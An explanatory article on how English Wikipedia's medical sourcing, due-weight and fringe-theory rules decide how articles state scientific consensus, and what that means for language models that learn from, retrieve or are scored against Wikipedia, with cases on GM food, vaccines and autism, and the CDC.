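# Wikipedia's sourcing and fringe-theory rules as a guide to scientific consensus for language models

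## What it means to take Wikipedia as a guide to scientific consensus

Many of Wikipedia's science articles, which volunteers write and edit, state how far researchers agree on a question. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn those statements and repeat them. For example, editors of English Wikipedia have written that there is a scientific consensus that food from the genetically modified crops now on sale poses no greater risk to human health than conventional food, and that each new food still needs its own testing before it goes on the market. Someone who asks a chatbot whether scientists agree that genetically modified food is safe to eat may get that answer without opening Wikipedia, because its text can be used in a model's training, retrieval and scoring.

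In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which commonly includes Wikipedia. The model usually keeps a statistical trace of an article's wording rather than a copy it could consult, and that trace reflects the article as it was on the day it was collected.

Retrieval happens later, while the model is answering. A search tool fetches documents that look relevant, the software adds their text to the question, and the model answers using both. If one of the documents is a Wikipedia article, its sentence about consensus can reach the user almost word for word.

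A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Some benchmarks of factual accuracy use Wikipedia as the answer key, so a model scores higher when it agrees with the article. Developers who then adjust a model to raise its score spread the article's claims further.

The word "consensus" can mean two things here. Scientific consensus is the position that the great majority of experts in a field hold on a question, as shown by reviews, expert bodies or surveys. Editor consensus is agreement among Wikipedia's volunteers on what an article should say. Editors usually write only "consensus" for both, which invites confusion. A dispute over genetically modified food shows the difference. Numerous articles included a sentence about a "broad scientific consensus" on its safety. In *Talk:Genetically modified food/Archive 12*, an archive of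 the page where editors discuss that article, one editor reported that a request for comment (a structured discussion open to all editors) had closed with no consensus for the sentence. The volunteers had failed to agree on how to describe the scientific consensus, which was not evidence that toxicologists had changed their minds.

A language model that relies on Wikipedia to judge scientific consensus is using a consensus proxy, an easily consulted source that stands in for a direct measurement of what experts think.

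### Why people use a proxy

The direct way to check for a consensus is to survey scientists, as has been done for genetically modified food. Pew Research Center's *5 key findings on what Americans and scientists think about science* (2015) compares a survey of the American public with one of scientists connected with the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large general society. It reports that 88% of the scientists called such food generally safe to eat, against 37% of the public, the widest gap on any topic in the comparison. This loosely supports the gist of Wikipedia's sentence. However, the survey is more than a decade old, covers one country and included scientists of all disciplines, while a consensus in the strict sense is one among experts in the field. "Generally safe" is also a simpler claim than "no riskier than conventional food".

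Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, find that surveys of scientists tend to have low response rates, limited international coverage or slow results, and that many are hard to enlarge or repeat. The leading survey on climate change had a response rate of 25%. A supposedly global survey on the origin of COVID-19 had 168 participants. Peter Vickers, the Durham University philosopher who led the work, said in Times Higher Education that earlier surveys each drew fewer than 2,000 responses.

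The team's own survey was much larger, and it suggests that wording affects the answers. In June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries asked 20,085 scientists to rate, on a five-point scale, the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied, and 93.2% of them agreed. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, only 78% did. Six months later, the team surveyed CONICET again with a Spanish statement that replaced "beyond reasonable doubt" with "scientific evidence shows us", and more than 99% of the 143 respondents agreed. It is unlikely that so many Argentine scientists had changed their minds about the virus in six months. The original phrase may have read awkwardly to them. The local coordinator had also introduced herself as a philosopher, which may have led some recipients to think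 the question was about the limits of knowledge.

Vickers and colleagues treat their 93% as a baseline. If only 93% of the scientists surveyed agreed with such a plain claim, another claim presented in the same form doesn't need a higher score to count as a solid consensus. Pew's 88% looks stronger compared with 93% than with 100%, although the two surveys asked different people different questions.

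The other place to look is published reviews. A review is a secondary source that weighs together many primary sources, which are reports by researchers of their own studies. But reviews are scattered across journals and go out of date, and most of them judge the evidence without estimating how many experts accept the conclusion. Vickers and colleagues point out that the exact claim a reader cares about may not appear in the literature at all. *How can scientists bring research to use* (2012) reports that HENVINET, a research consortium on environment and health, considered writing a series of reviews when it was looking for a way to measure consensus. It then realised that these would provide one more piece of evidence, not the wide agreement it wanted. It settled for an initial assessment and asked outside experts to rate their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

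Wikipedia is attractive because its editors have already gone through the sources and summarized them on a single free page in fairly plain language. But the editors do not measure scientific opinion, and their rules discourage them from trying. Wikipedia's page on scientific consensus advises that the encyclopedia should not be among the first to declare one. It cites a guideline that any claim that most scientists hold a view needs a reliable source that directly says so. A Wikipedia sentence about consensus is therefore meant to report somebody else's reading of expert opinion, and that reading may itself rely on a proxy.

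### From the experts to the answer

The route from what experts think to what a chatbot's user reads has five links.

| Link | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts to published reviews | Specialists' views appear in reviews and in statements by expert bodies | Nobody has written a recent review, or its authors are untypical of the field |
| Reviews to editors | Editors find the best reviews and judge their standing | Editors miss them, or lean on a weaker source |
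| Editors to article text | Editors settle on wording that matches the sources | A quarrel leaves the wording vague, or a careless edit adds an error |
| Article text to model | The model learns from the article or fetches it | The copy is out of date, or the model receives only part of it |
| Model to answer | The answer repeats the claim at the strength the article gives it | The answer loses a qualification or gains unwarranted confidence |

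Any one of these can fail while the others hold, as happened with Wikipedia's entry on acid rain. Gene Likens, a key figure in the discovery of acid rain and president emeritus of the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies, has complained that the entry received near-daily edits, some of which introduced egregious errors, even though scientists had understood the mechanics for decades. The experts agreed and had long since published their findings, so the failure was in the editing. This is one scientist's observation, and it doesn't show how long the errors stayed up, which largely determines how likely a model is to pick one up.

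The last step, from the article to the model's answer, can fail just as easily even when the article is sound. A model might draw on a sound article about genetically modified food but leave out the condition that each new food needs testing. The user would then read an unqualified consensus that isn't in the article.

Anyone who tests models has to consider each link separately, because a benchmark that uses Wikipedia as its answer key can expose failures only in the last two. If the editors have misread the reviews, the benchmark will reward models for repeating the mistake and mark down those that report the experts' views correctly. A right answer is also only weak evidence that the chain worked, since models also learn from journals, textbooks and news, and may have learned the answer there.

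### How Wikipedia governs itself

The middle of the chain depends on how volunteers make decisions. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, operates the site, but under the English edition's policy on policies and guidelines, editors normally run the project and make its rules. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, reports more than 40 million registered users in May 2021, of whom nearly 140,000 were active. About one editor in four works mainly on the English edition.

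Three core content policies bind them:

- **Neutral point of view (NPOV):** articles represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion.
- **Verifiability:** readers can check that the information comes from a reliable published source.
- **No original research:** editors may not publish their own findings, or combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.

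Suppose a plant geneticist wants to add to a Wikipedia article that nearly all researchers consider genetically modified food safe. The geneticist can't rely on personal knowledge of the field, because verifiability requires a published source. Citing twenty favourable studies and inferring a consensus from them isn't allowed either, because that would be original research. Even with a suitable source, the neutral point of view policy (NPOV) still governs how much space the article gives to scientists who disagree. Two guidelines give more specific rules for contested science, one on medical sources and one on fringe theories, which Wikipedia defines broadly as ideas that depart significantly from the prevailing view in their field.

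Wikipedia's policies require articles to follow their sources, so an article can repeat its sources' mistakes. Under the verifiability policy, editors must leave out a claim that no reliable source supports, even if they are certain it is true. An earlier version of the policy made the threshold for inclusion "verifiability, not truth". The policy also bars editors from citing Wikipedia articles as sources, partly because an article could end up relying on a publication that had copied it. Editors must instead confirm that the works an article cites support its text, and then use those works directly. By that standard, a chatbot's answer based only on the article is inadequately sourced.

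Wikipedia's pages of rules and advice differ in authority. A policy describes a standard that all users should normally follow. A guideline sets out best practice for meeting such standards in particular contexts, and allows occasional exceptions. An essay is advice that any editor or group may write without wide agreement. Editors cite all three by similar abbreviations, such as WP:NPOV, so an outsider can mistake an essay for a rule. If a guideline appears to conflict with a policy, editors may assume that the policy prevails until somebody revises the pages. More often, editors must decide which advice fits the case. For example, the general guideline on sources accepts newspapers as usually reliable, while the medical one advises against them for certain technical purposes.

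Disagreements about an article start on its talk page, the discussion page attached to it. When one editor undoes another's change, the earlier wording normally stays until the editors reach a consensus on something new. If they cannot, they may take the dispute to a noticeboard, a central page where editors with no stake in the article give their opinions. One noticeboard deals only with whether a source is reliable enough for a given statement.

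Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales and has become a severe critic of it, calls its consensus an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. He argues in *End decision-making by "consensus"* that true consensus became impossible once the community grew large. The complaint has some force because Wikipedia's rules favour existing wording, so a sentence can survive when editors can't agree on a replacement. But the complaint is about agreement among editors. An article may suggest more agreement among its editors than there was and still describe the state of the science correctly.

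Administrators and the Arbitration Committee have formal powers over the editors in these discussions. The English edition has roughly a thousand administrators, who can block users from editing. Editors become administrators through an open vote that generally requires about 75% support. The Arbitration Committee is a panel of 13 to 18 volunteers, elected by editors by secret ballot in annual elections, that takes on disputes nothing else has resolved. Steinsson explains that both deal primarily with behaviour. They can punish an editor who keeps undoing other people's work, but the other editors decide whether that editor was right about the science. The committee has also dealt with genetically modified food. Wikipedia's contentious topics page on genetically modified organisms lists special restrictions, including limits on how often an editor may undo changes. According to the same page,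 the committee declined in May 2016 to order a binding request for comment on a dispute in this area.

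## How Wikipedia's medical sourcing rules decide what an article may say

Wikipedia has separate, stricter sourcing rules for health. The guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, which editors call MEDRS, covers any statement about human health in any article, including articles on alternative medicine. According to its 2020 text, the rules exist because many people look for health information on Wikipedia, even though its articles are not meant as medical advice.

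Editors can follow MEDRS much like a procedure. They decide whether a statement is biomedical, find the right kind of source, rank the evidence, check its age, and then word the statement to match the evidence.

### From a claim to a source

The guideline illustrates the first step with a fictional product, Dr Foster's Magic Purple Pills. The claim that the pills cure everything needs strong medical sources. An ordinary reliable source, such as a newspaper, is enough for the claim that Dr Archibald Foster invented them and put them on sale in 2015. One sentence may need both kinds of source. An ordinary source can support the statement that the pills come one to a box, but the explanation that nobody ever manages to swallow a second one is a medical claim. The standard applies to each statement rather than to the whole article, so an article about a food supplement can cite newspapers for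 the company's history and review articles for the supplement's effects.

For a biomedical statement, editors look for one of three kinds of source: a review in a reputable journal, a textbook or other book by experts, or a guideline or position statement from a national or international expert body. A narrative review is an expert's general survey of a field. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated, repeatable method to select the studies that bear on one question, and some also combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis.

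Editors also have to check where a review appeared. Under the medical sourcing guideline, warning signs include a publisher with a reputation for weak peer review, a journal missing from the MEDLINE database of medical research, and a paper outside its journal's normal scope, such as a cancer trial in a psychiatric journal. Journal supplements are unacceptable if a company with a stake in the results paid for them. Editors should also read the whole paper before citing it, because the abstract may misrepresent its conclusions.

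Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write for Wikipedia, puts the rule more bluntly in its training material, advising them to avoid nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews, even those by top researchers in top journals. It adds that a paper ruled out this way isn't necessarily bad science.

Editors then rank the evidence. MEDRS uses a hierarchy from medicine that places randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments at random, above studies in which researchers only observe.

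| Kind of evidence | How editors may use it |
|---|---|
| Meta-analyses of randomised controlled trials | As the best evidence that a treatment works |
| Systematic reviews that include non-randomised studies | As support, though less reliable |
| Narrative reviews | For context, including the quality of the evidence |
| Single randomised trials, followed by observational studies | Sparingly, with little weight and a clear description of the finding |
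| Laboratory and animal studies | With a clear label, and without implying that the result holds in people |
| Case reports and anecdotes | Editors should avoid them |

Editors rank sources by their type and the quality of the publication, and should not carry out their own detailed peer review. They also may not reject a meta-analysis in favour of a single trial because they dislike the meta-analysis's funding, selection of studies or conclusions. People without medical training can apply this ranking, and two editors who disagree about a treatment can still agree on which source ranks higher. But study type is only a rough guide to quality, so a careless meta-analysis outranks a careful trial.

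According to the 2020 text of the medical sourcing guideline, newer reviews on many topics will have superseded one that is more than about five years old. Editors should read widely enough to catch a full cycle, in which later reviewers respond to earlier ones. They should not prefer a review just because it is the newest, or replace a strong old source with a weak new one. Sources for a history section can be older, as can the systematic reviews in the Cochrane Library, which their authors routinely maintain.

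### Selenium and vitamin E

The last step is choosing the wording, and the guideline includes a worked example. Doctors once thought that selenium and vitamin E supplements prevented prostate cancer. A large study published in 2010 found that they did not, either alone or together, and that vitamin E might raise the risk.

Editors may include the result before any review has covered it, because a large trial with a surprising outcome can be worth mentioning, but they have to present it as the finding of one study. The example sentence in the medical sourcing guideline begins with "A large study published in 2010 found" and also mentions the earlier belief.

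Once reviews exist, editors should preferably cite them instead of the study and state the finding plainly, as in "Neither vitamin E nor selenium decreases the risk of prostate cancer". They keep the warning that vitamin E "may" increase the risk. If no review appears within a reasonable time, which the guideline does not define, editors should remove both the claim and the study.

The finding is almost the same in both versions, but the second is in Wikipedia's own voice, meaning that it states the finding as fact without attributing it to anyone. To a reader who knows the rule, "a study found" suggests that editors had no review to cite, or that nobody has updated the sentence since one came out. A language model that shortens "a 2010 study found that the supplements did not reduce the risk" to "the supplements do not reduce the risk" has skipped the stage at which reviewers check the result.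 The shortened answer would have turned out right here, because later reviews agreed with the study, but it might not with another study.

When a claim is missing from an article, someone reading the article cannot tell whether editors removed it for lack of a review or nobody ever added it.

### Why editors distrust single studies

The guideline's main argument is that attempts to replicate published results often fail. In 2011, scientists at the drug company Bayer reported replicating the results of only about 20 to 25% of the prominent studies they examined. In 2012, scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen reported replicating the results of 6 of 53 high-impact publications, or 11%.

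The rule is broader than these figures support. Bayer's scientists wrote about potential drug targets and Amgen's about preclinical cancer research, so both dealt mostly with early laboratory work, not large trials in patients. The guideline does apply the argument especially to laboratory experiments. For something like the 2010 supplement study, a stronger argument is that even a well-designed randomised trial will occasionally give a false result, and a review of several trials is less likely to reach a wrong conclusion because of one of them.

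The rule can keep out claims like the one that vaccines cause autism, which became prominent through a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. The paper described 12 children, which makes it a case series, near the bottom of the hierarchy. It proved to be fraudulent, and the journal retracted it in 2010. If Wikipedia and MEDRS had existed in 1998, editors could have kept the paper's conclusion out of medical articles without knowing about the fraud.

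MEDRS also forbids editors to cite primary studies in order to rebut a review. Suppose an editor finds three small trials in which vitamin E seemed to protect against prostate cancer, and adds them after the statement that it doesn't. Even if each citation is accurate, the editor has implied that the trials cast doubt on the reviews, and Wikipedia's policy against original research forbids editors to add such conclusions of their own. The reviewers may also have considered the same trials and excluded them for good reasons that the new sentence would not mention.

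The ban matters most on subjects where one side has a long list of papers. Anti-vaccine activists commonly cite studies that claim a link between vaccines and autism, and without the ban, editors would have to argue over them one at a time. An editor who thinks a review is wrong can still find another secondary source that disagrees with it. The article can then describe the controversy as experts have.

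### Gaps, delays and flawed reviews

Editors cannot report findings that no review has covered, except those from the occasional large trial. This is likely to affect rare diseases and new treatments most. If an article doesn't mention a treatment, that is therefore poor evidence that the treatment doesn't work, or even that nobody has studied it. Editors may relax the instructions about recent sources in areas with little progress or few reviews. Under the guideline, an unproven remedy with only poor independent sources probably doesn't deserve an article. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia, which doesn't have to cover everything, but people will ask chatbots about those remedies anyway.

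Articles can also lag behind research, because reviewers need time to collect and weigh new studies, and editors then need time to find the review. Textbooks are often several years behind. A review published in 2021 would still be roughly within the five-year window in 2026, even if its search for studies ended in 2020. The delay matters most when expert opinion is changing quickly.

But waiting also avoids mistakes. In 2024, researchers published a study claiming that a COVID-19 vaccine could produce autism-like traits in the male offspring of rats. Other scientists soon criticised its methods, and the journal retracted it in the summer of 2025. A Wikipedia article that had waited for a review would have lost nothing. The rule excludes some true early results in order to keep out false ones. That seems worthwhile for animal and laboratory work, because early laboratory findings often fail.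 It is less clearly worthwhile for large trials, which is presumably why editors may report those provisionally.

Articles that rely on reviews can also repeat their errors. In 2022 the journal *Toxics* published a review suggesting that early exposure to the aluminium compounds in some vaccines is linked to autism. If editors judged sources only by type, this review would outrank any single study that found no link, however large. The checks on journals are supposed to prevent this. Wiki Education gives the journal's publisher, MDPI, as an example of a predatory publisher, one whose journals charge authors without properly reviewing their papers. Wikipedia's article on vaccines and autism mentions the review but also states that there is no substantial evidence for a link with aluminium.

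Those checks do much less against a flawed review in a respected journal. Editors who spot the flaw can't point it out in the article until an expert publishes a criticism, and the error can stay in the meantime. The usual defence is that volunteers, many of them anonymous and without medical training, would make more errors if they judged the studies themselves. That is plausible, but only comparing finished articles with the evidence can show how accurate they are.

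### When a health agency breaks with other experts

Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline, MEDRS, treats reviews and position statements from national and international expert bodies as ideal sources. Its 2020 text lists the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization, the British National Health Service and others as reputable bodies. Their statements can normally stand in for expert consensus because specialists have weighed the evidence. If politicians override the specialists, a statement may look just as official but no longer reflect what experts think.

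The CDC's website used to state that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*, the agency changed the page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. The page now says that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* compares the two versions and notes that the new one echoes the views of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary.

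The American Academy of Pediatrics and more than 40 other medical, health and patient groups immediately condemned the change in a joint statement. The academy's announcement, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *CDC Website Changed to Include False Claims About Autism and Vaccines* (2025), cites more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that found no link between vaccines and autism. The CDC's new wording also sets a standard that no research could meet. Studies can show that any effect must be very small or rare, but they can't rule out every possible effect, so the same sentence could be written about almost anything.

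Three parts of MEDRS weigh against treating the question as open, although a national health body now did so and a mechanical reading of the guideline might seem to require editors to follow it. First, an organisation's formal scientific reports can equal the best reviews, but its public guides are generally less authoritative than the research behind them, and a web page for the public belongs with the guides. Second, when major bodies contradict each other, editors apply the due weight rule and weigh them by their standing. Third, if official advice departs from the best evidence, editors should cite the scientific literature and explain the difference.

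In November 2026, a year after the CDC revised its page, Wikipedia's article on vaccines and autism still stated as fact that vaccines do not cause autism and described this as the scientific consensus. Its sources included a 2014 meta-analysis and a 2020 Cochrane review. A section on US politics said the revised CDC page contained several false statements and, according to CDC staff, had bypassed the agency's required scientific vetting. In effect, editors used the reviews and the other health bodies as evidence about vaccines, and treated the CDC's new page as a political event to report.

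Anyone can check that the CDC had moved away from the reviews and from nearly every comparable body. That explains why editors stopped relying on it better than the possible objection that they trusted the CDC only while they agreed with it. The decision still took judgment, because the guideline refers to "widely respected" health authorities without saying how an authority loses that respect. Editors had plenty of reviews and other bodies to compare with the CDC. A similar change would be much harder to notice on a question that only one agency had examined.

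The article's introduction still lists the CDC among the authorities that reinforce the consensus, and only a footnote explains that the agency's website now states a different position. A model that receives the sentence without the footnote could misstate the CDC's current position even if it gets the science right.

Vaccination schedules are a harder case because they are recommendations, not findings. In 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose their replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own schedule each year, which had usually matched the committee's. Sohrabji (2026), in *CDC No Longer a Reliable Source for Vaccine Information, Says Noted Pediatrician*, reports that the two now differ, most prominently on vaccines for hepatitis A and B, COVID-19, the respiratory virus RSV, and measles, mumps, rubella and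 chickenpox. Richard Besser, the paediatrician in the title, worked at the CDC for 13 years and now recommends the academy's schedule.

The split has since spread into everyday practice. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice*, describes how some paediatricians were by July steering patients away from the CDC to other websites, including their own. In September, IFLScience's *Top US Medical Groups Say The CDC Can’t Be Trusted* (2026) covered medical groups' plans to publish their own advice on winter vaccines.

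MEDRS has a precedent for such a clash in the disagreement between the World Health Organization and the American Heart Association over how much salt people should eat. Editors can report both positions, attribute them and give each its due weight. Wikipedia's article on US vaccination policy still describes the advisory committee as responsible for the national recommendations, but it also reports the dismissals and describes some of the new members as anti-vaccine activists. Attribution keeps such an article accurate, but readers have to judge the source themselves, because a sentence beginning "The CDC recommends" can be true and properly sourced yet no longer be good evidence of what most specialists would advise.

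A formal report would be a harder test of the guideline than a web page. Helen Tager-Flusberg, an emerita professor at Boston University, leads a group of more than 320 autism scientists. After the website change, she told KFF Health News that Kennedy had hired longtime anti-vaccine activists and researchers to review vaccine safety at the CDC. She expected them to conclude that vaccines cause autism. If the agency published that conclusion as a systematic review, editors could not dismiss it as a public guide, and under MEDRS they could not reject it for its funding or its conclusion. They would need published criticism from other experts, or stronger reviews, to counter it.

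## How due weight and the fringe-theory guideline set the wording of contested claims

Editors use MEDRS to choose sources for health claims. To decide how much space each view should get in any article, whether on health, geology or physics, they use due weight, the part of the neutral point of view policy that allots space in proportion to a view's prominence in reliable sources. A separate guideline on fringe theories adds detail for ideas far from the mainstream. Due weight and the fringe-theory guideline largely determine whether an article states a claim as fact, attributes it to somebody, adds a warning or leaves it out.

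### Space in proportion to the sources

Under due weight, editors should ignore how popular a view is with the public or other editors. Pew found that the American public was much less convinced than scientists that genetically modified food is safe. An article can report those doubts as public opinion, but it should not give them extra space in its account of the safety evidence.

Jimmy Wales proposed a rough test on a mailing list in 2003, and the policy still includes a paraphrase of it. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if it is true and an editor can prove it.

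The policy's example is the flat Earth. The article on the Earth doesn't directly mention the modern belief that the planet is flat, because even one sentence would exaggerate the belief's standing. A separate article can describe the belief at length, but it must make clear which parts describe the minority view and explain the majority view well enough for readers to see the difference. The length of such an article is therefore not evidence that scientists support the belief.

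Weight also depends on placement, detail, pictures and links. Two accurate statements can mislead when an editor puts them side by side. The policy's example is a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving disputes it. Naming one person on each side makes an overwhelming majority and a tiny minority look equal.

If reputable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, editors should describe both positions, preferably using a source with no stake in the dispute. There is no formula for the cases in between. A few researchers who publish a great deal can make their view prominent in the literature, so a minority view that gets a tenth of an article's space isn't necessarily held by a tenth of the field.

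### Why the policy rejects false balance

False balance means presenting a marginal view and a well-supported one as if they had similar standing. The policy quotes a 2011 statement by the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, which warned that adding an opposing view without regard to due weight can make a scientific question look more controversial than it is. Broadcasters could still include such a view, but they had to make clear how credible it was. The Journalist's Resource, a site that helps reporters use research, recommends mentioning expert consensus in a story for a similar reason, since audiences may not otherwise realise that the expert they are hearing contradicts it.

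Wikipedia's essay *Neutrality does not mean relativism* says that the neutrality policy does not entitle every view to a place in an article, though newcomers often assume it does. Editors may leave out a claim that the Apollo Moon landings were a hoax if including it would lend it credibility, or they may describe it alongside the established scholarship.

Attribution can create false balance too. If an article began "According to NASA, the Earth is round", the statement would be true, but readers might wonder who disagreed. The policy therefore tells editors to state uncontested facts plainly. It also tells them not to state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts.

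### What counts as fringe

The US Civil Air Patrol adapted Wikipedia's fringe theories guideline for its own wiki, CAPipedia. The adapted version's wording may differ from Wikipedia's current text, but its main rules are the same. The term "fringe theory" covers ideas in science that have little or no scientific support, as well as conspiracy theories and esoteric medical claims.

Editors must first decide which field to consult. According to Wikipedia's page on scientific consensus, the members of a discipline determine what is scientific in it, and promoters of pseudoscience have no say. But homeopaths could call themselves a discipline, and they agree that homeopathy works. The guideline avoids this result by having editors judge a view against the whole surrounding field, here medicine, instead of a group of specialists or supporters. This is sensible for homeopathy but less obviously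 right for a technical dispute that only a few specialists have studied closely, because most of the surrounding field may never have examined the evidence. The guideline also says that some subjects have no academic specialty of their own, and that scholars deserve less weight outside their own fields.

The guideline then divides ideas into pseudoscience, questionable science and alternative theoretical formulations. It bases this approach on a ruling in *Requests for arbitration/Pseudoscience*, a case that Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee heard from October to December 2006. The committee deals mainly with editors' behaviour, so the ruling had an unusually direct influence on how articles describe science.

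**Pseudoscience** presents itself as science without meeting scientific standards. Editors may apply the label without further justification to obviously bogus proposals, such as perpetual motion, including Stanley Meyer's "water fuel cell". They may also apply it to ideas that scientists generally regard as pseudoscience, such as astrology. The idea has to claim to be scientific, so Santa Claus's flying reindeer don't qualify. Bad research isn't always pseudoscience either. Fraud alone does not make a paper pseudoscience, and editors should follow reliable sources in describing fraudulent papers such as Wakefield's on vaccines and autism.

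**Questionable science** covers hypotheses that have a substantial following but that critics call pseudoscience. An article may report the criticism, but shouldn't call the hypothesis unambiguously pseudoscientific while a reasonable amount of academic debate continues. The guideline gives no example and doesn't define "reasonable", which leaves editors a lot of discretion.

**Alternative theoretical formulations** come from within the scientific community. Articles should explain how they relate to the mainstream view without calling them pseudoscience. Scientists once heavily criticised continental drift because nobody knew of a plausible way for continents to move. The idea became mainstream after plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. The guideline also lists the existence of Troy, the Norse colonisation of the Americas and the Big Bang as ideas that later became mainstream.

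To tell an alternative formulation from pseudoscience, editors can ask what the idea is for. Alternative formulations usually adjust theory at the frontier of a science to explain puzzling evidence. Pseudoscience usually proposes changing basic laws of nature so that some desired phenomenon can happen, and supports this with anecdotes, weak statistics (as in parapsychology) or a dubious premise (such as homeopathy's claim that water has a memory).

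That test describes the extremes well, but its examples are less helpful because all four alternative formulations turned out to be right. An editor in 2026 has to classify hypotheses that are still unsettled, and many respectable ones will turn out to be wrong. The guideline forbids editors to guess which. An article should describe the present state of knowledge and change only after expert opinion has changed, so Wikipedia would have accepted continental drift only after experts did.

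### Ideas that experts have ignored

Many unusual ideas have received neither support nor criticism from experts. If no reliable source describes an idea's standing, editors should assume that experts have not considered or accepted it, and must not present it as accepted. They also need a source before they present it as rejected or call it pseudoscience.

The fringe-theory guideline gives the example of autodynamics, a proposed alternative to Einstein's special relativity. No reliable source about special relativity mentions autodynamics, so the article on special relativity shouldn't mention it either, even as a link at the end. The article on autodynamics should still link to special relativity. An article on astronomy, however, may mention astrology, because plenty of reliable sources explain how the two differ.

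A model could easily mistake an idea's absence from the main article for rejection by scientists, when the omission shows only that good sources on the main subject rarely discuss the idea. It could also make the opposite mistake and treat one published paper as scientific acceptance. Peer review means that a journal judged the work fit to publish, and under the guideline, editors should not present a new hypothesis as consensus merely because it has passed peer review.

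### Sources for and against a fringe idea

Supporters of a fringe idea usually write far more about it than anyone else. If editors counted all of that material, the idea would look important and well supported. Editors therefore rely mainly on independent sources, those outside the network of supporters, to decide how much space each part of the idea gets, and they leave out any point that no independent source covers. They can use supporters' own writing to show what supporters believe, but only once independent sources have discussed it and put it in context.

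An accurate quotation doesn't always belong in an article. The guideline's example is a statement by the Bigfoot Field Researchers Association that there is now scientific proof of a giant primate in North America. An editor could quote this correctly, name the association and still mislead readers by putting the quotation in the introduction or in a section on scientific evaluation. Editors may leave the statement out, but if they include it, they should present it only as the association's view.

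Scientists seldom write journal articles to refute the claim that the Moon landings were faked. If editors accepted only peer-reviewed criticism, Wikipedia's article on the subject could describe the claims in detail but include almost no rebuttal.

Under the guideline's principle of parity of sources, critics' replies don't need peer review if supporters make their case mainly in amateur or self-published work. An article on the Moon-landing claims can therefore use criticism from reliable websites and books. Similarly, in an article on creation science, editors shouldn't exclude supporters' views solely because they lack peer review. But in an article on a well-known topic with an extensive peer-reviewed literature, editors should leave out fringe ideas that appear only in obscure texts without peer review.

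Some fringe journals also claim to use peer review. The guideline lists *Creation Research Society Quarterly* and *Homeopathy* as unreliable, along with the *Journal of Frontier Science*, which used blog comments as its supposed peer review. Editors look for evidence that reliable sources outside the fringe group treat a journal as respectable.

Parity of sources makes citations harder to interpret. Few specialists have thought the Moon hoax claim worth a paper, so much of the case against it rests on websites. A program that scored each claim by the type of source cited beside it might wrongly rate that case as weak.

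### Reading the wording as a signal

A reader who knows these rules can infer something about experts from the form of a sentence, provided that the editors followed them.

| Wording | Example | What it suggests about experts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of fact | Humans and chimpanzees evolved from a common ancestor | Editors found no serious dispute in reliable sources | How large the majority is, and whether anyone has measured it |
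| Attributed view | The philosopher A. C. Grayling dismisses intelligent design as childish ignorance | The named person holds this view | How many others agree |
| View placed in context | Jacques Halbronn argues that Nostradamus's *Prophecies* are later forgeries, but most specialists disagree | Most of the field rejects the view | How large and how well qualified the minority is |
| View left out | The article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern flat-Earth belief | Good sources on the subject rarely mention it | Whether experts rejected it, ignored it or never encountered it |

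Claims that reliable sources don't seriously dispute belong in Wikipedia's own voice, even though the kind of evidence behind them varies. The guideline's example of an uncontested claim is that an electron has about 1/1836 of the mass of a proton, which is a measured quantity. Wikipedia states just as plainly that vaccines do not cause autism, which is a conclusion from many studies of people. Readers can't tell from the wording alone how precise the evidence is, how many specialists have examined it, or whether many people outside the field disagree.

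Attribution is the easiest form to misread because editors attribute a claim when good sources disagree, when a single study is the only evidence, or when the wording is harsh. Grayling's remark is attributed because its wording is harsh. According to the guideline, an overwhelming majority of scientists consider creation science and intelligent design pseudoscience, so many others share his rejection of them. A model that summarised the sentence as "some philosophers criticise intelligent design" would make intelligent design sound much more respectable than it is. The guideline also warns editors that if only a few people have bothered to dispute a claim, readers may assume that everyone else supports it.

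Context usually provides the most information, especially when it includes a phrase such as "most specialists". The neutrality policy accepts "most people think" only with at least one published survey. A reader can follow the citation to see who was surveyed and by whom. Without a citation, the phrase may only be an editor's impression.

An omission can be judged only in relation to a particular article, so somebody checking an unusual idea should look for an article about it as well as the article on the wider subject. A separate article mainly shows that independent sources have covered the idea in some depth. Creation science and the Moon-landing hoax meet this test because scientists, courts, NASA and others have discussed them extensively. Theories that John Wilkes Booth, Abraham Lincoln's assassin, escaped capture don't meet it and appear only in the article on Booth.

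These readings apply to the English edition. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes dozens of unique policies across more than two hundred language editions. A model that draws on several editions may therefore encounter sentences in the same style that were written under different rules.

### Is the test circular?

Due weight measures a view's prominence in reliable sources, but editors decide which sources are reliable. If they reject the sources that support a view, that view becomes less prominent by definition. In *Neutral point of view/Archive 61* (2022), an archive of the policy's talk page, one editor describes the rule in almost the same way, saying that views in reliable sources get much more weight than views in unreliable ones, however prominent they are across all sources.

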